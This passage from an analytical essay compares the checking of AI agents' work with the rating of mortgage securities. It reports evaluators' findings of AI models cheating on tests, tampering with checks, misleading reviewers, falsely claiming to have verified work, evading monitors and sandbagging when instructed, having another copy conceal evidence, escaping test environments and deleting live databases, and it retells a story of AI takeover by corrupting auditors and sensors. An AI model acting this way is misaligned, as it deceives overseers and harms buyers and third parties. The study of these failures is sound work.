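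None of these faults resembles the collapse of the mortgage index. Most answers remained usable, and when Anthropic tested the instruction to write briefly on a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Neither company says how many more tasks failed as a result. Suppose a fault raises a buyer's failure rate from 2% to 5% for 15 days in a year. The correlation between tasks done at the same time would be only about 0.002, and the standard deviation in a batch of 1,000 would be 7.5 failures. The known incidents show that a common shock is possible, but they were probably much milder than the shock in the example with 331 failures.

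Mild faults are harder to notice, though. If an agent's failure rate rises from 20% to 23%, even a buyer who knows the old rate exactly needs about 1,100 results for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At twenty tasks a week, collecting that many takes about a year. The buyer therefore has to rely on the provider, which sees far more results but still took weeks to explain some of these faults.

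### Reliance on the same models

When many people or organisations base their decisions on the same model, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. It doesn't necessarily raise the average number of failures, and may even lower it if everyone uses the best available model instead of several worse ones. The danger is that failures cluster. Dividing the 1,000 tasks equally among ten models with the same 2% failure rate illustrates this.

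| Who does the 1,000 tasks | Standard deviation of failures |
|---|---|
| One model, correlation 0.05 between tasks | 32 |
| Ten models, correlation 0.05 within a model and 0.02 between models | 22 |
| Ten models, correlation 0.05 within a model and none between models | 11 |
| Any arrangement with independent failures | 4.4 |

Using several models helps a lot if their faults are unrelated, and much less if they share the same faults. But the company builds up a much shorter record with each model, and if the ten models fail 3% of the time on average, it should expect 30 bad jobs instead of 20.

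Even users of the same model may not be equally exposed. Anthropic's routing fault affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on its own service, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Buyers on different platforms were partly protected from one another's problems.

Financial authorities worry about monoculture because a bank's AI errors, unlike errors in other AI work, can lead to forced sales, as the rating agencies' mistakes did. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that if widely used models have the same weakness, many firms could misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In markets, firms using similar models might take similar positions and then sell together under stress.

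Cecchetti and colleagues add that regulators' stress tests, which trace what banks owe each other, are poorly suited to catching a flaw in a model that all the banks rely on. They concede that the problem is old, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk management systems. They cite Gensler and Bailey (2020), who argued that wide use of deep learning could make this kind of herding worse, but they also note the opposite view, that AI could make markets more efficient by processing information better than people do.

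The most recent warning came from the European Central Bank in November. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) examines the growing use of AI by banks and asset managers for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. It found that institutions using the same technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

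These are warnings, and no banking crisis has yet started this way. In April 2025 the Bank of England still described the use of AI in credit risk management as being in its infancy. The Bank was also concerned that firms may be unable to switch quickly if a provider fails. A limited version of such a failure happened in June, when Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after the American government barred it from supplying them to foreign nationals (Fortune, 2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's older models. They also knew at once that something had happened, a great advantage they might not have if a model kept working but got slightly worse.

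### What gets past the reviewers

Checking might affect AI work the way pooling affects mortgages, by removing separate risks and leaving the shared one. A reviewer would catch the random slips, and most of the remaining errors would be ones that the agent and the reviewer share. This is an inference from arithmetic and the comparison with pooling. Nobody has shown it by following a buyer's accepted work over time.

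Part of it is easy to test. Take an agent and a reviewer with the same error rate p. By the joint-failure formula, the share of jointly missed errors that is due to correlation, over and above coincidence, is

ρ(1 − p) / (p + ρ(1 − p))

If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the correlation accounts for 37% of their shared mistakes when each is wrong 30% of the time, 69% when each is wrong 10% of the time, and 92% when each is wrong 2% of the time. So the inference that a shared mistake comes from correlation fails for weak models, whose errors often coincide by chance. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements agree, since most of the mistakes their models shared would have been shared without any correlation. The inference holds for good models, and more strongly as they improve, provided that the correlation doesn't fall at the same time.

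But two systems can share an error on one task without repeating it on the next. A common shock also requires that the errors reviewers miss be the ones that occur in clusters. Suppose an agent makes 15 random slips in every batch of 1,000 tasks, and in one batch out of 20 an unfamiliar document format causes another 100 failures. A reviewer catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the format errors. Review cuts the average number of bad jobs per batch from 20 to 6, but the standard deviation across batches only falls from 22 to 20. An ordinary batch improves from 15 bad jobs to 1.5, while a batch with the unfamiliar format only improves from 115 to about 92.

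The buyer is clearly better off with this reviewer. But after many batches in a row with only one or two bad jobs each, the company may stop inspecting, or build something that would fail if a batch had 92 bad jobs.

The bug that made Claude Code discard its reasoning is consistent with this picture. It got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product, and then affected many users. This is weak evidence, because the public hears only about the bugs that get through, and some of the bugs that reviewers catch would have affected just as many people. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and the related code they needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. So a newer model with more context may catch an error that earlier reviewers missed.

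### What a rollback can and cannot repair

The best reply to all this is that a provider can withdraw a faulty model and immediately stop new bad work, whereas the holder of a failing thirty-year mortgage is stuck with it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. Concentration spreads faults, but it also lets one company fix the model for all its users without any of them doing anything, which no one could do for the mortgages of 2006.

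The reply is strongest for faults that someone notices quickly. Most of the harm happens before anyone notices, and its size depends on how many jobs the buyer accepts during that time. A company that accepts twenty software repairs a week would have accepted about 43 during the 15 days of the reasoning bug, and about 97 during the 34 days of reduced reasoning. When Anthropic announced that it had fixed everything, it reset subscribers' usage limits, which gave them more use of the agent but didn't correct any code the agent had already written. Fortune (2026) reported that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous code, and a weakness of that kind stays in a program until someone finds it.

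Finding the affected jobs can be difficult. With the compiler bug, the same request might succeed once and fail the next time, so a buyer can't reliably identify bad work by running the task again. It helps to record the date, model and software version for every job. If the provider later announces a fault, the company can at least find and inspect the 43 repairs from those two weeks. It should also check anything it has built on them since, because if the agent filled a database with wrong values in March, reports that use those values will still be wrong long after the agent is working properly again.

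A rollback also needs a good version to return to. There was one for every incident in the table, because each fault came from a recent change. But a rollback can't fix an error that the models have always made. If the leading models all tend to overlook the same kind of liability in company accounts, last month's version overlooks it too, and a competitor's may as well. Hundreds of market studies could contain the error before one of the companies they cover runs into trouble and somebody checks its accounts.

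## What changes when the producer can shape the evidence?

An AI agent writes the deliverable, and often the tests and the progress report too, so it supplies much of the evidence that the buyer will judge it by. Its developer has also trained it to score well on checks. It can therefore produce bad work that happens to suit the buyer's check, whereas a mortgage stays the same whether or not an agency rates it. This problem is separate from accidental errors that every model shares, such as overlooking the same liability in a company's accounts, which would happen however the buyer checked the work.

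Gaming the check means producing work that passes a test without meeting the test's purpose. Of the differences between AI work and structured securities, this one probably hurts the buyer most. It is partly a difference of degree, though, because the sellers of securities gamed the ratings too.

### Choosing assets to suit the rating

*Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) used a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities to compare those that banks had put into 528 CDOs between 2005 and 2007 with those left out. Securities inside CDOs later suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of outside securities with the same initial rating. The downgrades were still 50% to 100% worse after controlling for initial yield and many other traits that a buyer could have observed.

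The securities in CDOs had offered higher yields from the start, so investors already thought they were riskier than their ratings implied. But even a careful buyer who studied the yields and everything else on record would have seen only part of the problem. Having more ratings didn't mean a security performed better, either. The worst performers were securities that appeared in both ordinary CDOs and synthetic ones, which pay according to the performance of securities they don't own. These had 2.5 ratings on average, compared with 2.1 for securities outside CDOs.

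This could happen without anyone knowing which securities were bad. Suppose a bank fills a pool with the highest-yielding securities in each grade. Since high yields usually go with high risk, it will tend to pick securities whose grades are too generous. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite research that found yield was the main factor in choosing securities for CDOs. The same research argues that most dealers probably didn't know how risky the CDOs were, since they ended up holding much of the risk themselves. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer's study is therefore good evidence of selection, but it doesn't show how much was deliberate. The CDOs in their study were also all insured by one of two bond insurers, so they may not be typical.

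The banks' access to the agencies' software let them adjust a pool before they asked for a rating. They gamed the rating only once, when the deal was issued, and after the sale, examining the mortgages didn't change them. An agent, by contrast, can repeatedly run a check, see the result and change its work during a single task.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how persistent this can be. AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks with rules about which methods they could use, then used another AI system to check each run for violations. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. Models often tried several methods, sometimes within one run. A setup error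 by AISI had made one task unsolvable, and the model working on it eventually tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

These were attempts, and AISI knows of none that succeeded unnoticed in its published results. That assurance comes partly from having people read the records of the runs, the kind of expensive inspection a buyer hopes to avoid. AISI also found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

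### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR encountered the same problem on its software tasks in June 2026, when it detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model obtained scoring information that METR had meant to hide.

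The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

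METR called none of these estimates robust. Excluding the runs with cheating left it with no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The 11-hour figure is the most useful for a buyer, because a faked success is worth nothing. It may understate the model's ability, though, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. The figure above 270 hours measures how long a task can be before the model usually fails to get past the scoring. A buyer who relies on similar tests and never checks how the agent passed them would see a success rate that matches the 270-hour figure, even though the agent's genuine successes match the 11-hour one.

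A buyer's instructions can make cheating more or less likely. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect the rate of cheating. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI suspects that the model's misbehaviour comes partly from its persistence, and reports that instructions stressing persistence can make the misbehaviour more pronounced. A buyer who tells an agent not to stop until every test passes may therefore get passing tests but little useful work.

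### Five chances to pass

Repeated submission can weaken a check even if the agent breaks no rules. Suppose 10% of jobs are bad, and a check catches 80% of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. Out of 100 jobs, 90 good ones and 2 bad ones pass, so about 2% of the accepted work is bad.

Now suppose the agent may submit each job up to five times. After each rejection it makes only superficial changes, so a bad job stays bad but gets a fresh 20% chance of passing. The probability that it eventually passes is

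1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Nearly seven of the ten bad jobs get through, and about 7% of the accepted work is bad. The check still catches 80% of bad work each time it runs, but it now provides little protection.

Agents also make real repairs. The table's last column assumes that the agent properly fixes half of the rejected jobs each time before resubmitting them.

| Submissions allowed | Bad share of accepted work, superficial changes only | Bad share of accepted work, half of rejected jobs repaired |
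|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 3.3% |

Forbidding resubmission would also prevent real repairs, which over five submissions raise the number of good jobs the buyer receives from 90 out of 100 to more than 96. A better remedy is a second check that the agent never sees, run once at the end. If that check also catches 80% of bad work, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, an agent that makes only superficial changes gets 1.3 bad jobs through, or 1.5% of the accepted work. The benefit would be smaller if both checks tended to miss the same errors.

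The number of attempts is useful evidence too. In the last column, with five submissions allowed, 2.2% of the jobs that pass on the first attempt are bad, compared with about 17% of those that pass on a later one. A buyer with little time for inspection should therefore start with the jobs that took more than one attempt. But an agent that can run the tests itself may make all its attempts before submitting anything, so the buyer sees only one submission, which passes.

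The example also assumes that the agent learns nothing from a rejection. If the agent learns something about the check from each rejection, and its chance of passing rises from 20% to 30%, 40%, 50% and then 60%, 93% of the bad jobs get through within five attempts.

Whether an agent makes real repairs or superficial ones depends on why its bad work passes. Its training may have rewarded passing by any means, its work may be convincing but wrong, or it may be concealing what it did. These causes can overlap, but they need different remedies.

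### Training that rewards a pass

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, whether it is a shortcut or honest work. This resembles the selection that filled CDOs with overrated securities, and it can happen without any person or model intending it.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) measured the effect on one of its own coding models. The team trained the model once with test results as the reward and once with a monitor added. The monitor examined the model's commands, the files it opened and its internet use, and reduced the reward when it recognised a suspicious shortcut. An AI reviewer regularly searched new runs for shortcuts that the monitor didn't yet cover. The team then tested both versions on three sets of software problems.

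| Average result | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A buyer who compared only the total pass rates would have chosen the version trained on tests alone, although about two in five of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. The other version passed fewer tests but had one and a half times as many passes without a flagged shortcut. This is encouraging because it suggests that better checks during training can improve the work as well as reduce cheating.

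But the monitor helped train the model and then score it, so the 0.6% includes only shortcuts the monitor could detect. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor missed, runs that used it would count as clean.

Agents that take shortcuts don't always pass more often. In a separate analysis of training runs, the Qwen Team found that 60% of all runs passed, but only 47% of those in which the agent tampered with the tests. The agent may have tampered mostly when it was already failing. It retrieved an existing solution in only 4% of runs, but 72% of those passed. Developers can block known shortcuts in a test environment beforehand, but that does less to stop an agent from looking for new ones.

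Buyers can't change how a developer trained a model, but they can adopt part of the monitor's method by recording what the agent does and searching the record for signs that it touched the tests or looked up the answer. The record should come from the system the agent runs on, because the agent can shape its own summary. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes developers making the same change in training by basing rewards on what an agent executed. It concludes that the difficulty of verifying agents' behaviour, rather than their ability, is often what limits training.

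### Convincing work that is wrong

Many developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. If people tend to approve of some kinds of wrong answer, the training can make those answers more common.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with paid reviewers, who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a program. For the programming task, training rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, which stood in for a hurried reviewer's check. The training raised reviewers' approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points but hardly made the programs more correct.

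After the training, reviewers found wrong programs harder to recognise and approved 47.9% of them, up from 29.6%. For wrong answers about the passages, the approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. A buyer with the same ten minutes would have accepted wrong programs at about the same rates as the reviewers.

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, so the reviewers relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them, whereas the wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test.

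When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the damage came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used short inspections and models with about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. It shows how the problem can arise, but is a poor guide to how large it is in a current model.

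More recent results are mixed. The Qwen Team saw a similar effect in 2026 when AI judges replaced people. Judges that scored web pages from source code and screenshots led a model to write longer and longer code, because length raised the score. A judge that clicked through the pages in a browser avoided this and produced a better model. On the other hand, OpenAI predicted from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent how much work it had completed about 30% less often than its predecessor, so this kind of error doesn't inevitably grow with each new model.

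The remedy is to use the work instead of judging how it looks, for example by running a program on realistic data or recalculating a study's figures from the original sources. Spending longer on a polished report may help less, because the AI's training may have rewarded the polish itself.

### Concealment

Deliberate concealment is harder to establish because it requires evidence of what the model was trying to do. In a case OpenAI describes from its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. OpenAI's monitor, an AI system that reads the model's reasoning, judged that the model knew this was untrue. After someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script simply contained the expected answer.

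Serious cases are rare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports, from OpenAI's chart, that about one in 400 coding tasks involved behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. That category is broader than concealment and includes deleting data without permission. A company that commissions twenty software repairs a week would see two or three such cases a year, if its tasks resembled those of OpenAI's staff.

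OpenAI attributes most of this behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. OpenAI had not seen the model take any action that its monitor judged part of a broader misaligned plan. It still considers it important that users supervise the model's coding work, especially over long runs. Transformer objects that such an agent's selling point is that nobody has to supervise it.

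Asking the agent what it did is an unreliable alternative. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which is why AISI doesn't take cheating to imply an intention to deceive. But a buyer gets the same false report whether or not the agent meant to deceive, so buyers should also check an agent's account of its work.

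### Does open misconduct mean that detection works?

METR takes some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had found the incidents, and the company shared them with METR. METR reasons that if OpenAI can detect these, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. A model penalized for revealing its intentions there may learn not to reveal them.

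METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR finds this especially plausible because in some of the incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that tests before release can't determine whether a model is evading detection, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

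Transformer reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. This result is already hard to interpret, because the model may have detected tests less often or may have detected them without writing it down.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra, the company's next flagship model, drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it also reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

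The number of flags depends on how much a model misbehaves and how much of that the monitors catch. Suppose the monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour.

| Share of Astra's misbehaviour caught | Change in actual misbehaviour if flags halve |
|---|---|
| 80% | down 50% |
| 70% | down 43% |
| 60% | down 33% |
| 40% | none |

The last row seems unlikely. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade, and Astra also did better than Sol in separate tests of whether it respects security limits and stays within its authority. But OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but the fall in flags may overstate the improvement.

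A buyer who uses an AI checker faces the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. If the checker raises fewer objections after an upgrade, the agent may have improved, or its errors may have become harder to spot. The buyer can plant twenty errors in finished work and count how many the checker finds. If it used to find sixteen and now finds ten, the drop in objections is not good evidence that the agent improved. Planted errors may be easier to find than the agent's own, so this test is better for comparing the checker with its past performance than for estimating how many of the agent's errors it misses.

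### Checks that have to keep improving

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed check stays effective as the producer becomes more capable. A good check has to be cheap enough to use widely, faithful to what people actually want, and hard to game, and the team thinks most checks meet only two of these criteria. Software tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges are cheap and can cover more, but a stronger model can exploit them. Human experts do well on faithfulness and resistance to gaming but are too expensive to use on everything. The team therefore proposes to keep rebuilding the check as the producer changes.

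It tried this with an AI evaluator for whole software projects, which are too large and varied for a fixed set of tests. The evaluator compared up to four versions of each project, and the team checked its choice against the original developers' tests. Early on, the evaluator often read the code without running it. It sometimes repaired the producer's mistakes before scoring the work, relied on the producer's own tests, or discounted failures. Over four revisions of its instructions, the share of projects where it picked the best version rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth revision, which added many more rules, lowered the share to 59.6%.

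This evaluator could favour the producer without being dishonest, just by accepting the producer's view of what counted as correct. A buyer can reduce this danger by giving the evaluator the original request and telling it to write its own tests and leave the work unchanged.

The team's general conclusion is too strong for work that the buyer can specify exactly. A script that compares every record in two databases stays just as accurate when agents improve, unless the agent can alter the script, its report or the old records. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code, guards against such tampering by running its tests in a separate environment, on a copy of the agent's work. Most of its tests also cover earlier steps, so an agent generally can't pass a new step by breaking something that used to work. Buyers can copy both precautions cheaply, but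 neither helps much if nobody can write a good test.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2021) imagines where this might lead if AI systems took over most of the economy. People can no longer understand the plans that AI systems make for factories and investments, so they judge the systems by results. Early failures are easy to recognise. One factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports an excellent quarter that brings in no revenue. People sensibly respond by imposing a large penalty whenever someone later corrects an audit, auditing the auditors, and installing more sensors.

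These measures work for a long time. The systems learn to make sure that nothing looks wrong, even in hindsight, so they avoid anything that people would later recognise as fraud. Eventually machines build and maintain the sensors as well. When the controls fail, the reports show no problem, because the systems have taken over the sensors and the data.

Christiano didn't offer this story as a prediction. In it, he assumed a harder technical problem and a more competent society than he expected, and he thought the story would be much less frightening if AI developed more slowly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the condition that makes the story possible. People can find and correct problems as long as they can read a record of what a system did and tell whether it was acceptable. They lose that ability when the system understands the work better than they do.

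Most buyers today are not in that position, since an expert with enough time could usually tell whether a piece of work is good. Christiano's story is more useful to them as a warning about penalties for errors discovered later. A provider that has to refund the fee for a bad database transfer has a reason to prevent crashes, which the customer will notice. It has much less reason to prevent the loss of a few hundred old records that nobody will ever look for. Refunds work best when the buyer also checks occasionally for faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

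The agent that writes a market study usually picks the quotations and figures that support it. A reviewer who sees only those extracts can confirm that they are accurate but can't tell what the agent left out. The buyer should give the reviewer all the source documents from the buyer's own files, and choose which parts to examine only after the agent has finished.

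## What else makes AI work harder to check than a bond?

Even with all the source documents and an agent that hides nothing, a reviewer still has to decide what would make a market study bad. A bondholder rarely has this problem, because the contract states how much the borrower must pay and when, so a missed payment means the bond has failed.

### When nothing counts as a default

A bond that pays in full may still have been riskier than its grade, but the holder has the money they wanted. The buyer of a study wanted good advice, which is much harder to observe. The recommended investment may lose money through bad luck even if the study was sound, or do well even if the study was careless.

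Suppose that good studies lead to profitable investments 60% of the time and poor ones 45% of the time. A buyer would need the results of about 67 investments, even if each result arrived the next day, to have an 80% chance of recognising a good source of studies with a 5% risk of mistaking a poor source for a good one.

A system design can be poor without ever causing a failure. The software may work from the first day but take twice as long to extend as it would have with a better design. The company notices only that changes are slow, and it has no better design to compare against.

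Catalini and colleagues use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that passes the tests and meets the targets but does not serve its purpose. One of their examples is a teaching AI that raises students' satisfaction by giving them the answers when they would have learned more by struggling.

The buyer can respond by writing the missing definition before the work starts. This works well for a database transfer, where every record must match, and for parts of a system design. A company can require the new system to process 10,000 orders an hour and to recover from a backup within 30 minutes, then test both. For a market study, it can require a source for every figure and a section on each of five named competitors. But a study can meet all these requirements and still reach a foolish conclusion. The buyer doesn't know the right conclusion in advance, so it can't write that conclusion into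 the criteria.

The criteria can instead name a judge, such as an experienced analyst who has to accept the study. That settles whether the work passes, but it brings back the cost of expert inspection. Experts also disagree, as the software maintainers in METR's experiment did.

For some studies, a better requirement is a set of dated forecasts, such as one of a competitor's sales next quarter. Ten forecasts give the buyer more to judge than one investment, but if they all depend on the same market, they provide less evidence than ten independent results would.

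Standard contracts don't supply the definition either. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will work broadly as the documentation describes, but doesn't promise that the output will be accurate. A vendor can therefore meet these terms and still deliver a worthless study.

### Losses larger than the price

An investor who buys a $100 bond without borrowing can lose at most $100, but a buyer who spends $100 on an AI agent can lose much more, and so can people who had no part in the purchase. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The rental businesses that depended on the software hadn't chosen the agent.

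An investor who bought structured finance using only savings could lose no more than the amount invested. Paying in cash doesn't limit a buyer's loss from AI work in the same way. The contrast is weaker for investors who borrowed, as many did, and structured finance also hurt people who hadn't invested in it.

Vendors' standard terms leave most of that loss with the buyer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, outputs come "as is", and the customer is responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The terms exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and other indirect damage, and cap any other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI sets a similar cap, but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

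Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month and a faulty database transfer costs it $30,000 in direct damage and $300,000 in lost sales. Under a cap of this kind, with lost sales excluded, it could recover at most $24,000, or about 7% of its loss. To recover even that much, it would have to succeed in a claim over output that came without a warranty.

Both companies do promise, without a cap, to defend customers against certain claims that their services infringe someone's intellectual property. A vendor can assess that risk for all its customers at once. It has a fair reason to treat bad work differently because, unlike the buyer, it usually doesn't know whether an answer will go into a school essay or a bridge design. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Catalini and colleagues expect vendors eventually to compete by guaranteeing results, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service",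 but these standard terms offer far less than that.

### What insurers cover

A buyer could insure against the remaining loss, but in 2025 and 2026 insurers were still deciding what to cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, drafted exclusions for generative AI with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The exclusions apply to general liability policies, and one of them, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI.

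In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Nobody yet knew how many would apply them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption of some version, but thought some insurers might prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. Older policies that don't mention AI may also cover it, because they don't exclude it.

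The ISO exclusions matter little to someone with a bad market study, which costs money but injures nobody. A broader exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 matters more. It applies to several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which professionals buy in case a client sues over bad work. It excludes cover for using AI to create content, and even for failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A consultancy with this exclusion could be uninsured if it sold a client a faulty study that an agent had written.

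Cyber insurance leaves a different gap. Most policies are written for a security event such as a break-in, but an agent can do damage with access the company gave it on purpose. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber insurers were clarifying how their wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. Some executives said parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for cases where an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, or where a single model causes losses at many organisations at once.

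An exclusion for the second case would give the policy a weakness similar to the senior tranche's. The policy would pay for scattered failures in ordinary years, but stop paying in a year when a common shock hit everyone. The insurer has good reason to want this exclusion, because pooling policies doesn't protect it against a shared loss.

Some insurers now offer explicit cover for AI. Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL as sellers of policies against risks such as false output and models that perform worse than expected. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover while American ones still focus on exclusions. The British insurer CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, according to *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026). In November,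 *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a policy for smaller firms, meant to cover losses that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out.

The market is therefore growing, but a buyer can't assume that an existing policy will pay. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found almost eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. But most AI litigation so far concerns matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so it provides little evidence of how often an agent's work is bad or what the failures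 cost.

### Damage before the final check

An investor can inspect a security before taking on any of its risk, but an agent may change files, send messages or spend money while it works, before the buyer has a finished job to inspect. PocketOS could not have saved its database by inspecting the finished job, because the agent had already deleted the data.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains how an error in a test environment, which should have been minor, reached the live system. The agent's access tokens had broad permissions. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single command delete a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed these arrangements more than the model, Claude Opus 4.6. His view is reasonable, since a person with the same permissions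 could have made the same mistake.

Other cases suggest this wasn't an isolated event. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of work. Claims Journal reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems without being directly told to, though nobody reported damage.

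With staged approval, the agent has to stop at certain points until a person lets it continue. The time this adds depends on where those points are. Suppose a job takes 200 actions, a person needs 2 minutes to judge one action or 10 minutes to judge a completed stage, and the agent waits half an hour for each answer.

| What the person approves | Approvals | Person's time | Agent's waiting time |
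|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 100 hours |
| Each of ten stages | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| Only the five actions that are hard to undo | 5 | 10 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |

Approving every action takes most of a working day, and the person may stop reading carefully after the first hundred harmless requests. Approving each stage takes less time, but a nine-second deletion can happen in the middle of a stage. The last row offers the most protection for each minute of the person's time, if somebody has listed the dangerous actions beforehand. Software outside the agent should enforce the list, because an instruction to ask before doing anything dangerous doesn't help if the agent wrongly believes it is deleting test data.

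The buyer can avoid much of this problem by having the agent work on a copy. For instance, an agent can build the new database beside the old one, and the company can compare the two before switching, so the final check again comes in time to prevent damage. This is the best answer for code, documents and data, but a copy doesn't help when the job is the action itself, such as paying a supplier or negotiating with one. For such work, the buyer can set a low spending limit and hold outgoing messages for an hour, which reduces the damage but also slows the agent down.

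### Who will still be able to check?

All these precautions depend on people who can recognise bad work, and Catalini and colleagues argue that automation will make such people scarcer. Junior staff traditionally learn by doing routine work beside experts. They see how jobs go wrong, and which details an expert examines or ignores. If agents do the routine work more cheaply, companies have less reason to pay juniors for it, and fewer people acquire the experience to review the agents later. The three economists call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and describe it with an equation for the stock of expertise, S:

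yearly change in S = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1 − γ) − d × S

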